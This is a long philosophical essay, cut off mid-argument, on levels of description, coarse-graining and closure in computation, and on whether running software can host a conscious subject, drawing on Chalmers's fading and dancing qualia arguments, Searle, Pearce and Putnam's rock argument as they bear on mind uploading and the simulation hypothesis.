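# Levels of Computation and Consciousness: Whether Software Can Host a Subject, and What Follows for Mind Uploading and Simulated Worlds

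## What a level of description is

A level of description is a way of dividing a physical system into states, together with the rules by which one state follows another. Most systems can be described at many levels. A physicist can describe a glass of water by the position and speed of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions are true of the same water. In the philosophy of mind, levels bear on the question of what consciousness depends on, and on the more recent ideas of mind uploading and the simulation hypothesis. Mind uploading is the proposal to transfer a person to a computer by simulating their brain in detail. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world may be a computer simulation. In their usual form, both ideas require that conscious beings can exist in running software, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether they can.

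### One machine, four descriptions

Suppose a computer is running a program, written in the programming language Python, that simulates a network of neurons. An electrical engineer can describe the machine as several billion transistors, each passing or blocking a current. A programmer who works close to the chip can describe it as carrying out machine instructions, such as copying a number from memory, adding it to another, or jumping to a different instruction if the result is zero. The chip cannot run Python directly, so another program, the interpreter, carries out the Python code. This allows a third description, in terms of lines of code, named variables and their current values. A neuroscientist looking at the same machine might leave all this out and report that neuron 512 has just fired and that the voltage in its neighbours is rising.

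All four people are right, and they are describing the same machine. The neuroscientist's description, however, requires some interpretation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, observe that a neural simulation consists of memory states and arrays of numbers, which an observer reads as membrane potentials and synaptic weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons). Now suppose that the network is a complete and accurate model of a human brain, and that someone claims there is a conscious mind in the computer. The claim leaves open which description the mind would belong to. It might be the one in terms of neurons, since the modeller copied the brain only at that level. It might be the one in terms of transistors, since the machine physically consists of them. The machine might also have no mind at any of the four levels.

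### Experience, subjects and functionalism

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to scrape a knee or taste chocolate, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. "Experience" is another word for phenomenal consciousness, and qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a pain. Sentience is the capacity for experience, especially experience that feels good or bad. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) notes that some writers use "sentience" as a synonym for consciousness, while others use it only for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A subject is a single possessor of experiences, who has all the experiences of a given moment together. Someone who sees a face and hears a voice at once is one subject with both experiences,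 whereas a deaf person who sees the face and a blind person who hears the voice are two subjects with one of those experiences each.

Phenomenal consciousness differs from what philosophers call access consciousness, which a system has when information inside it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A machine could clearly have some access consciousness, but it is difficult to say whether it could also have experience.

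Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. A heart is the usual comparison, since it is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant roles are computational and that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, complain that people often conflate the two. A functionalist may well hold that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and on the regulation of a living body, and that nothing that merely processes data could fill that role.

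According to Kanai and Ma, a physical system implements a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and follow one another as the computation requires, across the whole range of inputs and not just on one recorded run. Researchers have long disagreed about how much more than this an implementation needs.

### Coarse-graining, supervenience and Marr's levels

Coarse-graining redescribes a system by grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state. Formally, it is a many-to-one function *f* from a set *X* of fine states to a smaller set *Y* of coarse states. In a memory chip, *X* might be all the voltages a cell can hold and *Y* the two values 0 and 1. The function sends every voltage below one threshold to 0 and every voltage above another to 1, and the designers ensure that the cell does not settle between the two thresholds.

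Coarse states supervene on fine ones, which means that the coarse state cannot change unless the fine state does. Because *f* is a function, it maps identical fine states to the same coarse state. But the fine state can change without changing the coarse state, as when a voltage drifts slightly while the bit stays at 1. Coarse states are therefore multiply realisable, meaning that many different fine states yield the same coarse one.

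Any grouping of fine states produces multiple realisability in this sense. Chandaria and colleagues warn against confusing it with substrate independence, the much stronger claim that the same experiences can occur in different materials if the organisation is the same. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious still, although it studies how natural systems might run something like software. The causal relations among the fine states determine which coarse processes can take place, so some processes may be possible only on certain kinds of substrate. For example, nobody can build a memory cell from a material that has only one stable state.

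The best-known levels of description in the study of the mind are the three that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level specifies what a system does, such as sorting a list of names. The algorithmic level specifies the procedure, and there are many procedures for sorting. The implementation level specifies the physical means, which could be a laptop or a clerk with index cards. Chandaria and colleagues restate this as two many-to-one maps, one from implementations to algorithms and one from algorithms to tasks, so that each higher level supervenes on the one beneath it.

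The shared name makes it easy to confuse computational functionalism with Marr's computational level. Most computational functionalists hold that consciousness depends on the procedure, which puts their view at Marr's *algorithmic* level. Campero and colleagues also find a second version, which they trace to Alan Turing, in which the mapping from inputs to outputs is enough for consciousness. That version is at Marr's computational level.

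Marr's scheme also does not fit the Python machine neatly. Chandaria and colleagues give Python code on a laptop as an example of implementation, which is fair for someone interested in the simulated neurons. But the interpreter is itself an algorithm that the chip has to implement. Whether something counts as algorithm or implementation therefore depends on the purpose of the description, and a computer with several layers of software contains a stack of such pairs.

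### The critical level

Defining levels as coarse-grainings turns the question of what consciousness depends on into a question of how much detail a description needs. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as the coarsest level that retains the structure relevant to consciousness. A coarser description can make two systems look the same even though their experiences differ, while a finer one adds details that don't affect experience.

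Theories of consciousness can be sorted by where they put the critical level. Behaviourists put it at inputs and outputs. Typical computational functionalists put it at the algorithm, so they think that rewriting the neural simulation in another programming language would leave any experience unchanged, provided the simulated neurons did the same things. Biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on features of living tissue, put it lower and hold that the simulation had no experience in either language. Marr's single implementation level cannot distinguish all the views that put the critical level below the algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues therefore divide it into three: the causal structure of the physical parts, the organism that maintains itself, and the organism together with its surroundings. With behaviour and computation, this makes five levels.

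They admit that a single critical level is "a modelling idealisation". The conditions for consciousness may be spread over several levels, and some theories make it depend on relations between levels, such as between processes inside cells and activity across whole networks. They therefore assign each theory the finest grain that any part of it requires. This keeps the scheme tidy, but a theory that is mostly about algorithms and needs one fact about cells ends up classed with theories that are about cells throughout. They also concede that a branching diagram would represent such theories more faithfully than a chain. Rosas and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect branching. The possible coarse-grainings of a system form a lattice, an ordering in which neither of two descriptions need be a coarser version of the other. For example, two unrelated programs on one chip are both coarse-grainings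 of the chip, but neither is a coarse-graining of the other.

Knowing the critical level, below which further detail stops mattering, would still not tell us whether a subject in the Python machine exists only at that level, or whether there is only one subject. Supervenience is transitive, so if the simulated neurons determine what a subject experiences, the transistors, which determine the neurons' states, determine it too.

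### Closed and leaky levels

A level is closed if its present state determines its next state, or the probabilities of its next states, without reference to finer detail. It is leaky if its future depends partly on detail that it leaves out. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) reserves the word "level" for descriptions that are closed, at least approximately, and uses "scales" for mere differences of resolution.

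For a deterministic system the condition is short. Let φ be the rule that takes each fine state *x* to the next. The coarse level is closed if it has a rule of its own, ψ, such that

*f*(φ(*x*)) = ψ(*f*(*x*)) for every *x*.

In words, letting the system take a step and then coarse-graining gives the same answer as coarse-graining first and then applying the coarse rule.

For a system that changes state by chance, the corresponding test compares probabilities. For example, a system might have four fine states, with a1 and a2 grouped into the coarse state A, and b1 and b2 into B. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next fine state, and the last column gives the total probability of landing in A.

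| Present state | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | Chance that the next state is in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| b1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| b2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| a2, altered | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

With the altered row set aside, a1 and a2 behave quite differently in detail, but the chance of staying in A is 0.7 from either one. The chance of moving to A is 0.4 from either b-state. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can therefore predict the next coarse state as well as someone who knows its exact state. The level is closed, and its complete rule has two lines: from A, the system stays with probability 0.7 and moves to B with probability 0.3; from B, it moves to A with probability 0.4 and stays with probability 0.6.

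With the altered row for a2, the chance of staying in A is still 0.7 from a1 but only 0.3 from a2. Knowing that the system is in A no longer fixes the odds of the next coarse state, so the level leaks. We can measure the leak in bits. If the system is in A and the two hidden states are equally likely, learning which one it is in gives about 0.12 bits of information about the next coarse state, compared with none in the closed version.

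A leak also makes the past matter. If the altered system starts in b1 and moves to A, it is equally likely to be in a1 or a2, and its chance of staying in A for another step is 0.5. If it stays, its chance of staying again rises to 0.54, because a system that has already stayed in A is more likely to be in a1. An observer who sees only the coarse states would see this as a kind of memory, since the system's history helps predict its next state even when its present state is known. Atay and colleagues describe such memory effects as a common result of coarse-graining that does not fit the underlying dynamics. Adding states to the coarse description can sometimes remove them. Here, splitting A into a1 and a2 would not be enough, because b1 and b2 lead to those two states with different probabilities. B would have to be split as well, which brings back the full four-state description.

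Mathematicians call the test in the table strong lumpability. It rests on a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, which Chakraborty (2026) sets out in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. The theorem says that the coarse process is memoryless for all starting probabilities of the fine states if and only if, for any two groups, every fine state in the first has the same total chance of moving to the second. A grouping chosen without regard to the dynamics will generally fail the test.

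How much detail a description drops has little to do with whether it is closed. In one of Chakraborty's examples, balls are divided between two urns, and at each step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The fine state records which urn each ball is in, while the coarse state records only the number of balls in the first urn. With 100 balls, the fine description holds 100 bits of information in the long run and the coarse one, by Chakraborty's formula, about 4.4. The coarse level is still closed, because the chance that the count goes up or down depends only on the current count.

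An important property can also be present at one level of a system and absent at another, even when the higher level is closed and both descriptions are accurate. Chakraborty constructs another four-state system that can go straight from state 1 to state 2 but never straight back, so its fine states have a built-in direction. When those states are grouped into two coarse states, the system's long-run behavior is statistically the same whether its history is played forwards or backwards.

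Software is the everyday example of a closed level. Rosas and colleagues point out that when a script executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what the electrons in the transistors are doing. They take this self-containment as the mark of software and distinguish three forms of it: informational, causal and computational closure. A level has informational closure if finer detail would not improve predictions about it. It has causal closure if every distinction that affects its future can be made at the level itself, so that one can control it without attending to the detail below. It has computational closure if the simplest machine that could generate its behaviour is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that could generate the fine level's behaviour. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, though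 the causal reading holds only if the observer observes the whole fine-grained system. They also prove that if the coarse state depends only on the present fine state, a level with informational closure also has computational closure, but it can have computational closure without informational closure.

Closure alone is a weak condition. A description with a single state, "the machine exists", is perfectly closed but uninformative. Rosas and colleagues note that a stream of pure noise is also closed, although it involves no computation. The definition doesn't mention experience either. Closure shows that a level has its own dynamics, but does not establish whether such a level can have a subject.

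Engineers work hard to make the levels of a computer closed, but the closure is imperfect. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, which could not be predicted from the program. A program that reads the clock may behave differently on a faster chip. The brain was not designed to have closed levels, and whether it has one above its chemistry is an empirical question.

### Virtual machines and stacking

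A virtual machine is a machine that exists as a program running on another machine. The physical computer is the host and the machine in software is the guest. Suppose the guest is an old games console. The host's memory contains a block of numbers that represent the console's memory and a few more that represent its registers, the small stores its processor works with. The host program repeatedly fetches the console's next instruction from the block, works out which operation it is, and changes the stored numbers as the console's circuits would have changed their voltages. The Python interpreter works in much the same way, except that no one built a physical version of the machine it imitates.

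The guest is a coarse-graining of the host. Many arrangements of the host's memory correspond to one state of the console, and if the program has no errors, the level is closed. Time needs coarse-graining too, since the host may take dozens of steps to complete one step of the guest, passing through intermediate states that correspond to no state of the guest. The definition that Rosas and colleagues use allows for this, because their maps can depend on a stretch of the system's history as well as its current state.

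A virtual machine of the kind just described reproduces the guest's successive states as well as its results. Campero and colleagues recall that Turing and Alonzo Church devised very different formal accounts of computation in the 1930s, and that Turing showed they cover exactly the same functions. A program translated from one into the other gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but it may compute them by different steps. This difference matters to anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the procedure.

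Virtual machines can be stacked because the guest is a machine that runs programs. If it is general enough and has enough memory, one of those programs can be another virtual machine. The mathematics of closed levels doesn't limit the number of layers. If the interpreter is a closed level of the chip, and the simulated neurons are a closed level of the interpreter, then the neurons are a closed level of the chip. The practical limit is speed. If each layer needs 50 steps to carry out one step of the layer above, three layers need 125,000 steps to carry out one step at the top.

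Leaks at one level of a stack do not necessarily reach the levels above. Some computers store a few spare bits with each word of memory so that the circuitry can detect and correct a flipped bit. The raw bits are then a leaky level, but the corrected words are a closed one unless several bits flip at once. Deliberate changes to a lower level need not affect higher levels either. An engineer could move the Python program to a different make of chip, or add another virtual machine between the chip and the interpreter. If the new arrangement runs the program faithfully, the simulated neurons would fire in the same order and at the same simulated times, and only the real time taken would differ.

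## The assumption that software can host a subject, and the case for it

The level assumption is that a subject can exist at a software level as well as at the level of the hardware. Suppose an extra virtual machine leaves the simulated neurons firing in the same order. Someone who concludes that the person in the simulation would not notice it is making the level assumption, because they presuppose that there is a person in the simulation.

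"As well as" is ambiguous here. It might mean that a subject can exist in software no less than in hardware, or that it can exist in software in addition to another subject in the hardware. People who rely on the assumption usually also take it for granted that a simulated brain has the same experiences as the original. There are therefore three claims, and it is possible to accept some of them without the rest:

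- *Hosting*: a subject can exist at a software level.
- *Matching*: a subject at a software level has the same qualia as the brain that the software copies.
- *Coexistence*: several levels of one physical system can host different subjects at once.

### What uploading and simulation arguments need

Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs both hosting and matching to be true. If hosting is false, the upload is what philosophers call a zombie, a system that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. According to the blog post *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the view that software could be conscious, grants that we could never know for sure whether an uploaded being was conscious.

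If hosting is true but matching is false, the computer hosts a subject, but one with qualia that the original person never had. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, thinks this is quite likely. He expects a simulated brain to have experiences organised like ours, because its states have the same relations to one another. But he expects the experiences to have a different "texture", because the states are physically different. He compares simulating a brain to transferring a 35 mm film to a digital format, which keeps the information but changes the medium.

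Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which has substrate independence as an explicit premise, also uses both claims. Bostrom asks us to consider that we might be any of many simulated people. The philosopher David Pearce points out on the website HedWeb that this requires their experiences to be subjectively indistinguishable from ours. Some form of the argument might still work if their experiences differed from ours, though, because someone who has only ever had one set of qualia can't tell by introspection whether it is the biological set or the simulated one.

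Neither uploading nor the simulation argument assumes that subjects can coexist at different levels, but denying that they can coexist can create a problem for both. The computer running the Python simulation has at least four levels: the simulated neurons, the interpreter, the machine instructions and the transistors. If only one level can have a subject, there might be no simulated person because the subject is at a lower level. Integrated information theory creates this problem because it allows consciousness at only one scale. Treating the levels as descriptions of the same subject would avoid the problem, but it is hard to see how an interpreter looking up variable names and a simulated person watching a basketball game could be one subject.

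### The argument for hosting and matching

Chalmers's argument has four premises:

1. Experience depends on physical systems in a lawful way.
2. It depends on their functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, whatever they are made of.
3. We can describe a conscious brain's organisation, at that grain, as a computation.
4. Any physical system that implements this computation has the same organisation as the brain.

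It follows that a computer running the right program has the same experiences as the brain. The argument does not require experience to be reducible to anything physical. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for a silicon copy of a brain to lack experience, and argues only that the laws of nature in our world rule this out.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls the second premise the principle of organisational invariance. A functional organisation consists of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all of them and on the system's inputs. What the components are made of doesn't matter. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects the level of neurons to suffice. The two systems must also be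 in corresponding states, since otherwise the principle would imply that you have the same experiences as a functionally identical twin who is asleep.

The invariance principle alone does not show that software can host a subject. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature prevented anything except neurons, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the like from having the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case there would be no conscious software, so the argument also needs its third and fourth premises.

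In *The Conscious Mind*, published a year after the paper, Chalmers supports those premises with a kind of computation he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values (*S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ), and a rule for each entry gives its next value from the current list and the inputs. Describing a brain would take one entry per neuron, plus entries for any other cells that matter. A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide it into parts whose states correspond to the entries and reliably cause one another to change as the rules require. Chalmers adds that each entry should depend on a separate region of the system, so that the causal relations hold between distinct parts. He thinks an ordinary computer running a neuron-by-neuron simulation qualifies, because each neuron has a memory location with a voltage, and the voltages affect one another in the same pattern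 as the neurons do. He concedes that the argument would need revising if a neuron's role required infinitely many states.

Invariance is the premise that needs the most defence. Before Chalmers, the debate had stalled. Ned Block had imagined the population of China organised to behave like the neurons of one brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive that 10¹¹ neurons should produce a mind, yet they do. He uses two thought experiments to try to resolve the debate.

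### Fading qualia

Suppose invariance is false, and a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as your brain but no experience. Surgeons now replace your neurons with chips one at a time. Each chip responds to the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and produces the same outputs, so your behaviour doesn't change. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a direct digital connection takes the place of the chemical link between them. At the end, you are a copy of Robot.

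If Robot isn't conscious, your consciousness must have disappeared somewhere along the way. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron took you from rich experience to none, and the surgeons could switch your experience on and off by swapping that one cell. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law has a discontinuity of this kind. Otherwise, your experience faded gradually. Chalmers calls someone halfway through the process Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of the noise and a throbbing headache, but he sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experiences haven't faded at all, and therefore that Robot is conscious too.

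John Searle suggests that Joe might instead know that he is going blind and try to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could be this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. Other critics point to people with blindness denial, who sincerely claim to see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

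These replies still assume that a rational, attentive subject can't be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers supports this assumption by appealing to every case we know, but all of those cases involve brains made of neurons. The dispute is about whether judgements about experience stay reliable when the material changes. A sceptic who doesn't believe Robot's claim to be conscious also has little reason to trust Joe, because Joe's claims come from a process with the same organisation as Robot's.

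### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't show that a silicon copy's experiences would match yours. The copy might have experiences as vivid as yours but see blue where you see red. People halfway through the replacement would then make no obvious mistakes, because they would still experience all the distinctions and intensities they reported.

For this case Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other. So two systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. Suppose that one is you, seeing red, and the other is Bill, seeing blue. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head, next to the neurons that do the same job, and add a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of your brain.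 When they flip the switch, you become a system like Bill, so the apple you are looking at turns from red to blue. When they flip it repeatedly, the colours dance before your eyes. But your functional organisation continues just as it would have without the switch, so you don't cry out or even lose your train of thought.

Chalmers thinks this is even harder to accept than fading, because the change is large and sudden and you are paying attention to it. He adds that anyone who accepts it should worry that their own qualia are dancing all the time, since molecules in the brain constantly change in ways that don't affect its functions.

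Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, is not persuaded by Chalmers's argument. He argues that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back, it is not absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Özkural reaches a similar conclusion about uploads. He expects an upload to report that nothing has changed, because its memories would also have the new texture of experience and it couldn't recall how things used to feel.

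Chalmers suggests that someone could in principle perform the switching experiment, and that the subject's report of a constant red would be evidence that is hard to dispute. I don't think it would be evidence either way, because the design of the experiment guarantees the same report whether or not the qualia change.

Chalmers also acknowledges that the argument can't rule out a shift too slight to notice, such as one from dark red to a slightly darker red. Another gap is that if the switch replaced half of the brain, it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Finally, a circuit that runs much faster or slower can't simply replace the original, so the argument leaves open whether a change of speed could alter qualia, although he thinks that would be quite arbitrary.

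He offers both thought experiments as plausibility arguments, and as such they are somewhat persuasive. Anyone who rejects invariance has to accept that experience could change drastically while everything the subject thinks and says about it stays the same. But someone who already believes that experience depends on biology may be willing to accept that consequence.

### From many chips to one processor

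At the end of the replacement, your skull contains billions of chips working in parallel and connected like neurons. In an upload on an ordinary computer, one processor, or a modest number of them, would instead update stored numbers in turn. A defender of uploading therefore needs a further step in the argument.

Chalmers makes a case that software can host a subject in his reply to Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese following a program's rules by hand and producing fluent Chinese answers, and concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers starts with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. Tiny demons replace her neurons one by one, and each demon calculates what its neuron would have done and stimulates the neighbours to match. Next, a single demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons, recording both neurons' states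 on paper. The mergers continue until one demon runs around the skull updating billions of slips of paper, each where a neuron used to be.

Chalmers argues that the functional organisation is the same throughout, so the fading and dancing arguments apply to the mergers too. On his account the system of slips sees the apple and the demon does not, because the demon is only a "causal facilitator" through which the slips affect one another. Searle also considers a version in which the person memorises everything. Chalmers replies that two mental systems would then exist in the same physical space. His answer to Searle therefore requires that two mental systems can coexist in this way, as well as that software can host one.

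Denying this step raises a problem similar to the one raised by denying the step that replaces neurons with chips. A system halfway through the mergers would behave just as before, and if its experiences had faded, it would be as mistaken about them as Joe. Anyone who found that intolerable in Joe's case has a reason to find it intolerable here.

A chip differs from a neuron on the inside but keeps the same connections to other components. Merging changes those connections. Neuron 512 used to act on its neighbours directly, but now its record affects theirs only through the processor, which must read it first. Whether the organisation is still the same depends on how we describe it. If we count the processor as a component, the network has become a star, with every record linked to a hub. If we list only the records and how they depend on one another, nothing has changed. To say that the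 second description is the one that matters for experience is to assume that a subject can exist at a level that leaves out the processor, which is very close to the conclusion the argument was supposed to establish.

Chalmers could reply that the description of the first replacement also leaves out the chips' inner workings. On his standard, the right grain is one that fixes the system's behavioural dispositions, and a list of the records and their dependencies does that. This is a fair reply to someone who already accepts the standard. But someone who thinks consciousness requires the parts to act on one another directly can accept every chip and still have a principled reason to reject the mergers.

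The requirement of separate regions creates a smaller difficulty. The slips of paper stay where the neurons were, but an ordinary computer may move data while a program runs, or store several values in compressed form. Chalmers allows that the details of his definition could change, so he could relax the requirement, but its purpose was to guarantee that the machine really had the organisation.

A single processor also differs from the brain in timing. If each of 10¹¹ neurons needs an update every millisecond, the processor has to perform 10¹⁴ updates a second to keep up. A slower processor couldn't take over part of a normally running brain, so the dancing argument would not apply directly. Chalmers answers that we can slow down the whole system before flipping the switch. But even a fast enough processor would perform changes one after another that used to happen at the same time. Campero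 and colleagues observe that requirements about timing, parallelism or synchrony conflict with the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not with its spirit. The single-processor step can therefore fail even if replacing neurons with chips preserves experience, and I think it is the weaker step.

### Minds as virtual machines

Some accounts of the mind also support the idea that software can host a subject, because they treat our own minds as software. Tomasik (2014) reports that Daniel Dennett describes the conscious mind as a serial virtual machine running on the brain's parallel hardware. In this account, the mind deals with one thing after another, like an ordinary computer, and culture provides some of its programs. A simulated brain would typically be the reverse, a parallel system running on serial hardware.

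The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki asks why, if consciousness is a simulation of a serial computer, real serial computers such as desktops are not conscious. Dennett answers that brains do more self-reflection. Tomasik replies that self-reflection comes in degrees, and concludes that a laptop deserves to be called marginally sentient. On either view, whether a virtual machine has a mind like ours depends on what the machine does.

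Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley contrast their view, virtual machine functionalism, with a simpler functionalism on which a mind is in one undivided state at a time. A virtual machine can run many processes at once, at different speeds, and these processes affect one another. Sloman and Chrisley regard them as real causes, although they are virtual. Chalmers uses automata whose states have many entries for a similar reason, because describing the whole system with a single unstructured state hides most of its workings. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, goes further. He holds that a physical system such as a brain can't be conscious, and that only the simulated self it produces can be.

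These accounts make hosting easier to believe, because they explain how something in software could have causes and effects of its own. They give much less support to matching, because two virtual machines might do the same things and still differ in their qualia, unless an argument like Chalmers's rules that out. The accounts also depend on the brain having something like a software level.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

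Searle and others object that a simulation of something is usually not the thing itself. A simulated storm gets nobody wet and a simulated stomach digests no food, so they ask why a simulated brain should produce experience. The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really calculates, since a phone running a perfect simulation of a pocket calculator gives real sums. Chalmers makes the same point with a more abstract example, arguing that a simulation of a system with a causal loop also has a causal loop.

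Chalmers suggests, as a general rule, that a simulation of an *X* is an *X* if being an *X* depends only on functional organisation. Storms fail this test because they also require air and water moving at certain speeds, so a slow system of billiard balls with the same pattern of causes would not be a storm. The causal loop passes. But the rule doesn't tell us whether consciousness is more like a storm or a sum. Chalmers groups it with sums because he thinks it depends only on functional organisation. Searle groups it with storms and digestion because he thinks minds depend on the causal powers of brains. The examples illustrate this disagreement but give neither side a reason to change its mind.

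We can't show that software can host a subject by saying that the simulated storm would be wet for simulated people standing in it, because this assumes that those people are conscious. Özkural considers a version of this reply, in which a quantum computer simulates the physics perfectly and recreates wetness for observers inside.

### David Pearce's questions

Pearce doubts that software could have experience, but he also asks whether, if it could, an upload would keep all of its qualia, or any particular ones, at every virtual level. If the textures of experience matter as little to the mind as the material of the pieces does to a game of chess, it is hard to see why each level should preserve them. Chalmers can answer that a faithful extra layer does not change the organisation, and that we could run the dancing qualia argument again with a circuit simulated at the new level. The chess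 comparison is also imperfect, because people constantly think and talk about their pains and colours, while the wood of a chess piece has no effect on the game. But these replies show only that an upload would make the same judgements about its qualia, and we would still need a reason to think those judgements were true.

Pearce also asks whether the experience would exist at the scale of atoms, chips or something larger, and how an abstract virtual machine could produce an experience located in space and time at all. Chalmers answers the second question by arguing that a program is abstract, like a recipe, but a running program is physical, like a cake. The experience would presumably be wherever the hardware is. That leaves the question of scale open, because the memory holding one simulated brain could be spread over several buildings. A functionalist will probably reply that a subject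 needs the right organisation but doesn't have to be any particular size.

He next asks whether stacked qualia would do anything. If a simulated world contains a computer that simulates another world, there might be a layer of qualia at each level, while the hardware at the bottom determines everything that happens. The qualia would then seem to have no effect, and it would be a mystery why simulated people ever mentioned them. Much the same problem already arises for brains. Chalmers accepts that science could in principle explain, without mentioning consciousness, why we judge ourselves to be conscious. He finds this counterintuitive and hopes that the same features of the brain are responsible for both the judgement and the experience. A stack of simulations would repeat the problem at every level that had a subject.

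Finally, Pearce asks whether the levels are strict or leaky, and suspects that leaky is more realistic. This is the easiest of his questions to investigate, because closure can be tested. He suggests that organic molecules in the brain may have functions that a coarser simulation would omit, and says that calling carbon merely a substrate begs the question. This is compatible with Chalmers's principle, since a copy that lacked some of the brain's functions would not have the same fine-grained organisation. If he is right, however, the simulation would have to be much more detailed.

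Pearce objects more generally that the simulation argument treats reality as though it literally had levels. A defender of hosting can accept that there is only one physical world, since even a closed level is just a coarse description of it. The difficult question is whether a subject can belong to such a description. The main objections challenge different parts of the level assumption.

| Objection | Claim under attack | How the objection works |
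|---|---|---|
| Which computation a machine performs depends on how someone describes it | Hosting | If there is no fact about which program is running, that program can't produce a subject. |
| The brain has no closed level above its chemistry | Matching | A simulation at the level of neurons would leave out detail that affects experience. Other software might still host a subject. |
| Only one level of a system can be conscious | Coexistence, and through it hosting | The hardware may win the competition, leaving no subject in the software. |
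| Separate operations can't combine into one subject | Hosting | The steps of a computation might each involve some experience without anyone having them all together. |
| A system with several levels would contain too many subjects | Coexistence | If every suitable level has its own subject, one computer may contain a crowd, with no clear way to count it. |

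## Whether a computation is in the machine or in its description

Whether a person is in pain does not depend on how anyone else describes them. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, and more recently the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner, have argued that which program a computer runs depends on how someone describes the computer. If they are right, running a program cannot be what makes a subject, and software cannot host one. Replies to their arguments have made the notion of implementation much more precise.

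### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam claims to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. His example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument that a rock carries out this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07:

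1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second, and so on up to *s*₇. By step 1, no exact state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Group *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇ into one coarse state, *a*, and *s*₂, *s*₄ and *s*₆ into another, *b*.
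4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

During those seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The method works for any automaton, including a program that simulates a brain. We would list the program's states in order and assign each successive slice of the rock's history to the next state. If running that program were enough for experience, the rock would have the experience. Putnam concludes that computational functionalism is false.

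Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a trace, the series of states that an automaton goes through on one run. A real implementation must also follow the automaton's rule in circumstances that didn't arise: if the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would go to *b*. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because slightly different weather at 12:01 could have put it into an exact state that belongs to neither of Putnam's groups. And if the automaton has further states, C and D, that don't come up on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that C leads to D. Critics sometimes complain that Putnam's groupings are unnatural, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support the complaint.

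Chalmers then shows that a modest repair deals with both problems. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of positions regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone puts it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive positions map to A, B, A, B. When it is at 2, they map to C, D and whatever follows D. If the dial had been at 2, the object would reliably have gone from C to D, even though this never happened. So every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this kind, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial.

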